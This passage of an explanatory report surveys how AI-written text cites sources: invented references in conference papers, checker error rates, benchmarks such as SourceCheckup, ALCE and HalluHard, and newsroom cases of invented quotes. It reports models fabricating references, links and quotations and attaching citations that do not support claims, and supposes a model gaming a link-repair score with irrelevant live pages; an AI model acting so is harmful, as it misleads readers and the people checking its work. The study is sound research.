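The second difficulty is the low base rate. If 2% of references are invented, only about one in six flags is correct even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent checkers. Precision at a conference may be lower still, because 2% is closer to the share of papers with an invented reference than to the share of references that are invented. If 0.4% of references are invented, nine of every ten flags from the cascade would be false. If ICLR had run it on 780,000 references, it would have produced about 29,000 false flags. If newer models do invent fewer references, precision will fall further.

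Models without lookup also tend to flag papers published after their training data ends. On correct references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%. In the same round of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data, stayed at 12% and 7%. Their training data may have included records of those papers, in which case they would have the same trouble with next year's papers. These false flags matter at a conference because authors are expected to cite recent work. Telling a model when its training data ends reduced them, but mostly because the model then gave no verdict. Looking papers up doesn't fully solve the problem either, because databases take time to add new ones.

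A checker's results on HALLMARK's artificial errors may not reflect its performance on real papers. Shi and colleagues tested checkers on an artificial set and on references from real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the artificial set but 48% of the correct ones in the real set. GPTZero's tool caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the sets are alike, but the share of correct references it flagged rose from 17% in the artificial set to 47% in the real one. CiteAudit was steadier, catching 95% of the faulty references in the real set and flagging 5% of the correct ones, although its developers also built the test.

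According to GPTZero, ICLR has hired the company to check future submissions (Fortune, 2026). If the tool's error rates resemble those in the CiteAudit test, people will still have to check every reference it flags.

### What counts as a hallucinated reference

Suppose an author cites a real paper with the right title and authors but names the wrong conference. CiteAudit would classify the reference as fake. Russinovich and colleagues would ignore the mistake, because they count only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists. Sakai and colleagues use an intermediate standard, counting a reference if nobody can find the work or if the closest match differs in at least two important details.

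ICLR's definition covers documents that do not exist and "egregiously incorrect" details, so the organizers must decide which errors are egregious. ACL's statement refers to nonexistent literature and does not explain how ACL treats a citation that lists invented authors for a real paper.

One could argue for a broad definition because a wrong detail can come from the same careless use of a model as an invented paper. Listing false authors also denies credit to the people who did the work, even if readers can still find the paper. But people made mistakes in references long before language models existed, which is an argument for a narrow definition. *Testing Our Foundations* found that most suspicious references were mismatches in the records, acceptable variants or ordinary errors. Its audit identified 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

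The choice of definition also affects which checker scores best. Four of HALLMARK's error types cover references to real works with wrong details. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on those types as false accusations, bibtex-updater on its own did better than the cascade. A conference therefore has to settle its definition before choosing a tool, and Kim and colleagues note that conferences have not agreed on one.

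The narrow definition is safer when failing the check leads to rejection, because a wrong venue is easy to correct and is weak evidence of how the author worked. Checkers can still report it for the author to fix.

### Whether rejection is a fair penalty

ACL's chairs argue that a citation is a formal claim that two works are connected, so an invented one damages the whole document. They add that other authors may copy it, and that authors who use a model must still check that every source exists and is relevant. Stringhini and Blackburn go further and call invented references misconduct. They say readers cannot trust the results of a paper whose references are false. They also object to letting authors just replace the reference, because the claim that a model wrote to go with it stays in the paper.

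Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI, and because reviewers accepted the papers for their substance. They would ask for a correction if a paper has only a few such references. ACL published their paper in 2026, the same year it rejected more than 100 others over nonexistent references.

NeurIPS took a similar position after GPTZero's audit. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post, quotes the conference's statement that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers do not necessarily invalidate the papers' content. For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The post's title sarcastically treats this defence as an admission that the research itself is not serious.

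Both sides are partly right. An invented reference is good evidence that the author did not open the cited work, whether the entry came from a model or from Google Scholar, but it is much weaker evidence that the experiments are wrong. Stringhini and Blackburn offer no measurements to support that inference, and Sakai and colleagues did not assess the quality of the papers they found.

The reference's role in the paper should therefore matter. Correcting the reference is enough if a model garbled the author names in a citation to a real paper, but not if a nonexistent study was the only support for an important claim, because the claim would still have no evidence. A single rule for both cases is easy to apply and discourages carelessness, but it punishes some authors far more than their mistake deserves.

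A harsher penalty also requires a more reliable check. Kim and colleagues point out that every flag is an accusation against a named author. ICLR's advance warning, repeated human review and right of appeal make its rejections easier to defend. ACL's statement describes human confirmation but no appeal, even though authors who submitted to ACL had more to lose.

Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, would rather change how authors produce references. Each paper would include machine-readable records of its references from DOI registration agencies, which a program could compare with the originals without interpreting a PDF. References without a DOI would still need a manual check. Spinellis doubts that this addresses the main problem, which is that authors cite dozens of works mostly to look scholarly. Spinellis therefore also proposes that conferences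 ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim.

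## Whether cited sources support the text: the SourceCheckup study

A reference can lead to a real work that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal reports in Chinese, gives the example of a real appeal judgment about a family's transfer of land rights. The AI report said the court regarded the transfer as a gift contract, but one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected the argument. In *BizSage* (2026), about 40% of the valid citations from one research agent came from unrelated fields. An existence check of the kind that ICLR and ACL ran would pass all of these references, so a support check is needed to find the fault.

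### How SourceCheckup works

SourceCheckup is an automated test of whether the sources a model cites for a medical answer support the claims in that answer. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024) describes the test's design and its results for five models. *Nature Communications* published an expanded version of the paper in 2025.

The team took 400 web pages each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, the UpToDate reference work for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, which avoided the risk that models had memorized an existing question set. Each model then wrote a short answer with a list of sources.

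GPT-4 split the answers into statements that could be verified separately. One answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic mutation develop disease from excess iron, and GPT-4 split this into two statements. A program downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page, so an answer with three statements and two sources took six comparisons.

A statement counted as supported if any page in the answer's list supported it. The team chose this rule because models place citations differently, and some only list links at the end of a paragraph. A footnote attached to the wrong page therefore did not count against a model if another page in the list contained the fact. However, a statement that needed two pages together counted as unsupported, because each page was checked separately.

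Three doctors judged 284 of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88% of them. It agreed with the individual doctors about 85% of the time on average, as often as they agreed with one another. In a separate review of 110 statements that GPT-4 had judged unsupported, doctors agreed with its verdict on 105.

### What the study found

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
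|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Only the first model could search the web. The others generated web addresses without searching. An internet archive held copies of at most 6.5% of their dead links that the team looked up, so most of those links had probably never worked.

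Even with web search, GPT-4 gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers. If those answers were about as long as the others, they account for roughly two thirds of its unsupported statements. Much of the gap between 99% working links and 69% supported statements therefore came from missing citations rather than from pages that failed to support a claim. The concentration of unsupported statements in answers without sources also explains how 54% of answers could be fully supported. With about six statements per answer, only about 11% of answers would have been fully supported if the unsupported statements had been scattered at random.

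GPT-4 with web search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions, which were more open-ended and often needed several sources. The expanded version of the study had similar results. It covered seven models, and 50% to 90% of their answers lacked full support, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). With web search, GPT-4o still left about 30% of its statements unsupported.

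### Source completeness as a number

Source completeness is the degree to which every claim that needs a source has one that exists and supports it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE with two rates that make this measurable:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need a source

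citation precision = citations that help to support their claim / all citations

An entailment model makes the judgments. For recall, it reads all of a sentence's cited passages together, so several passages can jointly support the sentence. For precision, a citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it.

Suppose the item about the medicine recall contains the sentence "The company has recalled batch 4417, its second recall since 2020." The sentence cites the recall notice, a regulator's list of past recalls and the company's annual report, which mentions neither recall. The notice and the list together support the sentence, so its citation recall is 1. Two of the three citations help, so its citation precision is two thirds. If the writer had left out the regulator's list, citation recall would be 0. Citation precision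 would also be 0, because the method gives no credit for a citation that supports only part of a sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

ALCE treats nearly every sentence as needing a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) first has a model decide which sentences need one. Its instructions require a citation for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for transitions or for summaries of claims already cited.

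Now take a draft with 20 claims that need a source. Seventeen of them carry one citation each, 16 of the cited pages load, and 13 of those pages support the claim. Then

link coverage = 17/20 = 85%

supported coverage = 13/20 = 65%

Supported coverage is the same as citation recall here. Citation precision is 13/17, or 76%. Counting only pages that load raises it to 13/16, or 81%. These figures all describe the same draft, so a published score is hard to interpret without its denominator. Of the seven claims that lack support, three need a citation and one needs a working copy of its page. For the other three, the writer has to find a better source or change the claim.

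A checker can help by reporting which repair applies. *CompareDR* (2026) tells the checker to label each cited claim as supported, partial, contradicted or insufficient material, and a claim without a source as "not cited". The checker may not treat a failure to fetch a page as a contradiction. It must also judge the original citation separately from whether the claim is true, so finding a better source later does not change the verdict on the original citation.

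That separation matters because a model can give a correct answer and then attach a source that doesn't support it. In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a program then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. These answers contained 38% of the expected facts, compared with 40% when ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages. But their citation recall was 27%, compared with 74% for the answers written from retrieved passages.

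High citation scores don't guarantee a useful answer either. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect recall and precision. Gao and colleagues therefore also score whether the answer is fluent and covers the expected facts.

### How the judge's errors change the score

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as judges of whether a page supports a claim. The test used 624 pairs of claims and pages from one long report with planted errors, and a person reviewed every label. One claim described the Taylor series, which is used to approximate functions, as a finite sum. The calculus textbook it cited covers the topic but defines the series as an infinite sum.

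GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had nearly the same F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B 47%. Their F1 scores imply that they accepted about 14% and 2% of the unsupported claims, respectively. The draft with 20 claims has a true supported coverage of 65%, but at these rates GPT-5.4-mini would report about 55% and GPT-OSS-120B about 35%.

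The planted errors probably made this test harder than ordinary work, and all the pairs came from a single document. Still, an editor who sees a low score has to read some of the rejected citations to tell whether the draft or the judge is at fault. The most expensive of the eight judge models cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences between them on factual support were within the margin of error.

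### Dead and invented links

It is easier to test whether a cited page loads than whether it supports the text. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a program to request each cited address. If the request failed, the program searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

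Across ten models and research agents, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were apparently invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rates of both and produced an average of 113 links per question. OpenAI's research agent had 10.1% dead links, but about two thirds of those pages had once existed. In a second test with three models, about 5% of links on business questions were dead, compared with 11% on theology, and 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health care and medicine were dead.

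The archive is incomplete, and the method counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. The rates of invented links could therefore be too high, although Rao and colleagues describe them as conservative. Link checkers can also mistake live pages for dead ones, because many publishers' sites refuse automated visitors. In the second test, 7% to 17% of links, depending on the model, returned one common refusal code. When the team opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. A gate that treated every refusal as a dead link would block many good citations to academic journals.

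A model can repair its own links if it has a tool for checking them. With the team's tool, urlhealth, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It remained unclear whether another 10% to 20% of links worked, mostly because sites blocked the program or put pages behind a paywall. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

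These results cover only whether a link works. A model could improve its score by replacing a dead link with any live page, even one that doesn't support the claim. In the draft with 20 claims, only one link is dead, so repairing it could raise supported coverage from 65% to 70% at most.

Links also break after publication. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. A page can also change while its address keeps working, and a link checker will not detect the change. A publisher that saves a copy of each page when it checks the claim can later show what the page contained.

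### HalluHard and models with web search

Web search has reduced the number of nonexistent references much more than the number of unsupported claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both on a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model had to cite sources throughout. In every subject except programming, a judge model took up to five claims from each answer. The judge searched for each cited source, read the full text where it could, including PDFs, and failed the claim if the source did not exist or did not contain the claim.

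One failed claim described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it limits SimpleQA to questions whose answers do not change over time.

The table shows how often each part of the check failed on research questions.

| Model | Reference failed | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
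| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With web search, the failure rate averaged over all four subjects was 30% for Opus 4.5 and 38% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models found the right papers but often could not open the PDFs, so they filled in the details themselves. Web search did not always help, since GPT-5.2 Thinking failed slightly more often on legal questions with it (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

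HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, and half of the research questions concern rarely cited papers, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The benchmark counts only claims that come with a reference, so a model is not penalized for leaving a claim uncited. The judge's verdicts on content matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time, on about 120 claims. The annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

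Both models date from late 2025. Newer ones have more built-in knowledge, but their citations may still not support what they write. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested systems on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers but scored only 0.42 for faithfulness to the documents it cited, while a simpler system that corrected its citations scored 0.76. The team concluded that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had answered mostly from memory when the search results were poor. Many of those answers may have been correct, but readers could not have confirmed them from the cited documents.

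### Long reports by research agents

Research agents search the web many times and combine the results into a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked reports that 14 models wrote in response to research questions. Their program paired each sentence with its citations and tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The results for five of the models follow.

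| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

The team also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make when searching. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine more sources.

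The way the program judged citations may explain part of the drop. Like SourceCheckup, it compared each sentence with one page at a time. More searching probably produces more sentences that correctly combine facts from several pages, which ALCE's method would credit. Other scoring methods give much higher figures. Rao and colleagues report that the research agents in DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of the same questions, scored 78% to 94% for citation accuracy in that benchmark's own evaluation.

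Text by human experts also falls short on automated support checks. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small model to judge whether cited articles supported 57,000 statements from medical guidelines, each with a single citation. The model found strong support for 24% and partial support for another 30%. These low figures may reflect the model's mistakes as much as problems in the guidelines, but reviewers did confirm 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline.

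An agent can cite a source that doesn't support a claim even when it has read a page that does. Research agents usually divide the work between several models. Some search and summarize pages, others write notes from the summaries, and one, the orchestrator, writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each model's output against the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 4% of short extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62% of summaries that combined several pages and 71% of the notes.

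Much of this faulty material never reached the final report. Of the errors that did, 85% arose when the orchestrator wrote the text. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that had none. The right repair for these mistakes is to restore the citation, because deleting every unsupported sentence would remove good information.

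Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited material and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Citation recall rose by 5%, and the reports did not get worse. Their automated method agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

### What citation recall and precision leave out

Both rates cover only the claims in the draft, so they can't reveal a fact that the writer left out. An item about the recalled tablets could have 100% citation recall without telling patients what to do with them. To detect the omission, a program needs a list of the facts the item must contain.

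*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) used such a list. Three models wrote reports about a phone's contents, and in a public test case all three included all 27 required facts. Yet across all the reports in the study, the share of unsupported claims ranged from 20% to 41%, depending on the model, so a check for omissions is not enough to show that a draft's claims are supported.

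Other requirements concern the reporting behind the text. If the item accuses the manufacturer of delaying the recall, an editor may want a second source for the accusation and a reply from the company, neither of which affects citation recall. A program can check for them only if someone has written down which claims need two sources and who must have a chance to reply.

| What may be missing | What a program can test against a list | What a person has to judge |
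|---|---|---|
| An important fact | Whether each listed fact appears in the draft | Whether the list is complete |
| A second source | Whether each listed claim has two supporting citations | Whether the second source had its own knowledge of the matter |
| A reply from the accused | Whether the draft has a reply, or the file has a request for one, for each listed name | Whether the accused knew the full accusation and had time to answer |
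| A separate origin for each source | Whether the cited pages share wording or link to the same document | Whether the authors relied on the same unnamed person |

Shared origins are the hardest of these to detect. If three news sites copy the same press release, an item that cites all three has three working links, and its citation precision would be 100% because each page supports the claim by itself. If the press release gives the wrong batch number, all three pages repeat it. A program can flag the similar wording, but an editor then has to find the original release and confirm the number with someone who did not get it from the release.

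Even a genuine, independent source that supports the claim may be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats suitability as a separate question that depends on the source's date, authority, study design and patients. A publisher can set rules for some of these, such as a maximum age for treatment guidelines, and a program can check the dates. Someone who knows the medicine needs to judge whether a study of hospital patients applies to people taking the tablets at home.

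## Checks before publication in newsrooms

The German news magazine Der Spiegel has built a tool that combines several of the checks described so far and leaves the final decision to a person. Its publisher has employed fact-checkers since the 1950s. Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team* describes a department organized by subject, whose members often have doctorates in their fields. Der Spiegel still publishes too many articles a day for the department to check them all.

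### Der Spiegel's fact-checking tool

The Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes the design of an AI fact-checking tool. A fact-checker pastes an article into the tool, and a language model extracts the statements that need checking, such as names, dates, places and specific claims. AI agents then compare each statement with the model's knowledge and with web search results. The tool gives every statement a confidence score and highlights those with low scores, along with sources. A fact-checker investigates the highlighted statements before publication.

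At the time of the case study, the tool was in beta and only parts of the design were working. Der Spiegel planned to add a search of its own press archive and was considering a wider release. The case study includes no detection rate, false-positive rate, threshold or measurement of time saved. Der Spiegel could measure the error rates by running the tool on drafts the department has already checked by hand and comparing the tool's flags with the department's corrections.

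Suppose an article contains 60 factual statements, three of them wrong, and the tool flags 80% of wrong statements and 10% of correct ones. On average it would flag about eight statements, two or three of them wrong. The fact-checker would look up eight statements instead of 60, but if the misses are independent, about half of such articles would still be published with at least one error. This would clearly be an improvement for articles that nobody would otherwise have checked, but a loss for articles that the department used to check line by line, if the fact-checker now looked only at the highlighted statements.

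The tool is also least useful for original reporting. If a reporter learned something in an interview yesterday, neither the model nor the web can confirm it, so a low score may only mean that the information is new. To check such a statement, the tool would need the reporter's notes or recording. Der Spiegel is aware that giving confidential research material to an AI tool raises data protection and security questions. A high score doesn't guarantee that a statement is correct either, because the model may make the same mistake as the reporter.

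### The Washington Post, The Daily Beast and Quartz

The Washington Post launched AI-written podcasts in its app in December 2025 despite poor results in internal tests. Users choose topics and AI hosts, and the feature generates an audio briefing from the Post's reporting. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that staff marked each script as publishable or not, and that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of testing.

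The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the share with serious errors. But even if the testers were overcautious in half the failures in the best round, about a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team still recommended going ahead, with a label warning users about errors.

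Less than 48 hours after the Washington Post launched its AI-generated podcasts, staff had found mistakes including mispronunciations, misattributed and invented quotes, and a source's opinion presented as the paper's own position (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*).

No failure rate in the Post's tests automatically stopped the launch. The tests also judged the product as a whole. Every listener can get a different script, so an editor can't approve one version for everybody. If 10,000 people each received a four-minute briefing, listening to all of them would take 667 hours. The paper already has both the scripts and the Post articles behind them, so a program could have compared the quotations in each. The kinds of error staff found suggest that this would have caught some of them, but not the misplaced opinions.

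The Daily Beast, a US news site, tried AI on its "cheats", news summaries of about 150 words. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. The Daily Beast's *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* requires journalists' involvement at every step, rigorous fact-checking before publication, and disclosure to readers. It does not specify what the fact-checker should compare the text with. For a summary, the obvious procedure is to compare each sentence with the original story, which takes longer than reading the summary to see whether it makes sense.

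The Daily Beast's president, Keith Bonnici, said in March 2026 that he had hoped to use AI heavily in the newsroom, until its journalists convinced him this was "the absolute wrong way to go". By then, the site was using AI mostly for production work such as uploading stories and pictures, and also for research and fact-checking, according to *AI is ‘direct contributor’ to increase profitability at The Daily Beast* (Tobitt, 2026).

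The volume of articles at the business site Quartz makes them difficult to check before publication. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and estimates the byline's output at about 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles are rewrites of other outlets' work.

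One person could read that much in about an hour and a half. But if each of the 52 articles had ten claims that needed a source, checking all 520 in an eight-hour day would leave 55 seconds for each and no time for writing or editing. One person working alone could not open the sources behind that many articles, so most of the checking would have to be automatic. The articles may still be accurate, and other people may help with them.

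### Five published errors

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette, records cases in which AI use in journalism went wrong. The table covers four cases from that list and a book by the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum. The last column is an inference from how each error arose, and the outlets did not report testing these checks.

| What appeared | Reviews before publication | Check that could have caught it (inferred) |
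|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*: 26 quotations that did not hold up | Five editorial rounds | Exact match with the cited source |
| The New York Times: an AI summary printed as a politician's words | The reporter did not check the AI tool's result | Exact match with the speech |
| Ars Technica: invented quotes from a software engineer | The reporter did not compare the quotes with the engineer's blog | Exact match with the blog post |
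| Chicago Sun-Times: a summer reading list with nonexistent books | None by the paper's editorial team | Catalogue lookup |
| Politiken: a fact box with wrong prizes and books | Required human approval, not carried out properly | Support check and catalogue lookup |

Rosenbaum's case is the best evidence that thorough editing can miss invented quotes. Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth came out in May 2026. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes more than 4,000 tracked changes by editors and proofreaders who questioned the citations. They caught obvious faults, such as dead links and false DOIs, but missed some errors that read smoothly. *How AI Reshapes Reality (and Our Trust in It)* (Harbinger, 2026) reports that about 20 quotes made up by AI got past some 30 people. That count is lower than 26, probably because some of the faulty quotations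 were real words attributed to the wrong source.

In April 2026, The New York Times published an article that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as calling members of parliament who switch parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper corrected the article more than two weeks later and said in a note that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The replacement quotation comes from a different speech, in which Poilievre said that voters should be able to petition to remove such members.

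The reporter at Ars Technica, a technology site, was also trying to extract real quotes. By the reporter's account, an experimental tool would not process the engineer's blog post because it described harassment. The reporter pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase from ChatGPT went into the article as a direct quotation. The site already banned unlabelled AI-generated material. Its updated rules also forbid using AI to extract or summarize anything that an article attributes to a named source. The new rule covers the step where the error arose, but it works only if reporters follow it. A program that compared the quotes with the blog post would have flagged the paraphrase whether or not the reporter had followed the rules.

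The *Chicago Sun-Times* printed its reading list in May 2025 as part of a supplement from King Features, a syndication company. A freelancer had used an AI agent to write the list, although King Features bans AI-created content. The *Sun-Times* later said it had inserted the supplement without review by its editorial team. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the list. Searching a library catalogue for the titles and authors would have shown within minutes that some of the books did not exist. Conferences check reference lists the same way, but the method should work better here because recent books from ordinary publishers are easier to find than obscure papers.

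Politiken, a Danish newspaper, has an AI tool that writes fact boxes from its own archive. After errors appeared in an article, its editor-in-chief said that somebody had used an open AI tool instead and that nobody had verified the result. The correction printed with the article differed slightly, linking the errors to tests of new tools based on the archive. In either case, the text was published without the human approval that the newspaper's procedures require. Publishing software could block an AI-written fact box until an editor has confirmed each entry, so that a forgotten review would delay the article instead of letting errors through.

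In four of these cases, the decisive check was not done, which supports enforcing an existing rule by blocking publication until the check is complete. Rosenbaum's book needed a different fix, because many people had worked on the text but none of them had compared every quotation with its source.

### Matching quotations word for word

A quotation match is stricter than a support check. The program takes the words between the quotation marks and searches the cited source for the same words in the same order, ignoring spacing, capital letters and punctuation. The recall notice used as an example earlier contains the sentence "Patients can return the tablets to any pharmacy." If a draft quotes the company as writing "Any pharmacy will accept returned tablets", a support check may pass it because the meaning agrees with the notice, but the quotation match flags it because the notice doesn't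 contain those words.

The New York Times asked several people quoted in Rosenbaum's book about their quotes. Their answers, reprinted in the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, show what such a program would have to handle. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotes attributed to her book were not in it and were scientifically wrong. A search of her book would have shown that the quotes were missing.

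Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. A program that checked the quotation against only the cited book would have flagged it, while one that searched the whole web might have found the words and passed it.

Another passage joined a real phrase by the philosopher Lee McIntyre to a longer one that he did not recall using, though it fitted his views. The program therefore has to match each quoted fragment separately. The journalist Kara Swisher "never said" the words attributed to her. If a draft gives no source for a quotation like hers, the program has nothing to search, so it should flag the missing source.

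This check also produces false flags, because editors shorten quotations, add words in brackets and translate from other languages, and a transcript may include hesitations that the reporter left out. If a book contains 400 quotations, 26 of them faulty, and the program flags all the faulty ones and 5% of the others, it would produce about 45 flags, 58% of them correct. Looking up 45 quotations is little work for a book that has already been through five rounds of editing.

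The program would also have to run on the final text, after the last person or model has changed it. Rosenbaum writes that AI tools "fixed" some quotes during editing, so a quotation could have been correct in an early draft and wrong in the printed book. Rosenbaum's advice after the affair is to open every link an AI tool supplies and confirm that the exact quoted words are on the page.

Checking what goes into the model can prevent some errors. In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske removed seven paragraphs from an article and corrected two quotes. According to Tobitt's list, a journalist had asked an AI tool to summarize expert quotes from an earlier article but had not included that article, and the tool made up the results. A fixed rule that stops the summarizing tool from running without an attached source document would have given the journalist an error message instead of a list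 of invented experts.

Text comparison misses some other deceptions. The magazine *Science* removed an article in September 2026 after learning that its author had impersonated the freelance journalist Caroline Williams and had apparently used AI to write it. The draft had gone through several rounds of editing, and *Science* has found no specific factual errors in it. Two of its quotes had already appeared in other writers' stories, so an editor who searched for them would have found them and might have accepted them as genuine. The editors and the people interviewed had dealt with the impostor only by e-mail. To expose the fraud, someone would have had to contact Williams through an address or number that did not come from the pitch. The editors now plan to speak to writers by phone or video, although the magazine's managing news editor doubts that this is a perfect system.

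### How often AI gets the news wrong

A list of scandals can't show how often AI-assisted articles are wrong, because it leaves out the articles that were right and the mistakes that outlets fixed quietly. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes one such fix at McClatchy, a US newspaper chain with an AI tool that turns its journalists' work into new articles. Journalists had reviewed an article and confirmed it as factual, but after publication an editor found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The paper deleted the line without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy.

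*News Integrity in AI Assistants* is a better source for the base rate. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the study in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news in 14 languages. According to Radiodays Europe, there were 30 core questions. The broadcasters' journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

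EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the attribution was missing, misleading or wrong to a serious degree, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Some answers were out of date, including one about the Pope. A date check could catch such errors by requiring a recent source for any statement about who currently holds an office.

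The rate of serious sourcing problems that a newsroom should expect depends heavily on which assistant it uses. The EBU and BBC report such problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the other three assistants. If all four gave equal numbers of answers, the overall average implies a rate of about 17% across the other three.

At base rates like these, missed errors are a bigger worry than false flags. A check might catch 80% of the answers with serious sourcing problems and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 100 answers, 31 would have such problems, and the check would flag about 25 of them along with 7 others, a precision of 78%. It would also pass six faulty answers, about one in eleven of those it let through, and a newspaper that printed serious sourcing errors at that rate would soon lose its readers' trust.

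The study tested consumer assistants answering questions, whereas a newsroom may give a model its own verified notes, which should lead to fewer errors. The models it tested are also more than a year old. The study was the second round of the research, after a BBC study from February 2025, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Without newer figures from the same method, a newsroom has to measure the error rate in its own drafts.

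Two cases on Tobitt's list include a count of the articles examined. In one, the technology site CNET audited 77 financial explainers that editors had produced with an AI tool, and in January 2023 it issued corrections on 41 of them, some for details as small as an incomplete company name. The editors had outlined the articles and edited the drafts before publication, so this is an error rate after human review, though for a much older model.

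In the other count, a reporter found quotes that could not be verified in 15 of 53 posts on a journalism blog by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive. Vandermeersch had trusted AI summaries of reports and turned paraphrases into quotations. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people misquoted argues that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability.

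### Whether a person has to read AI text before it runs

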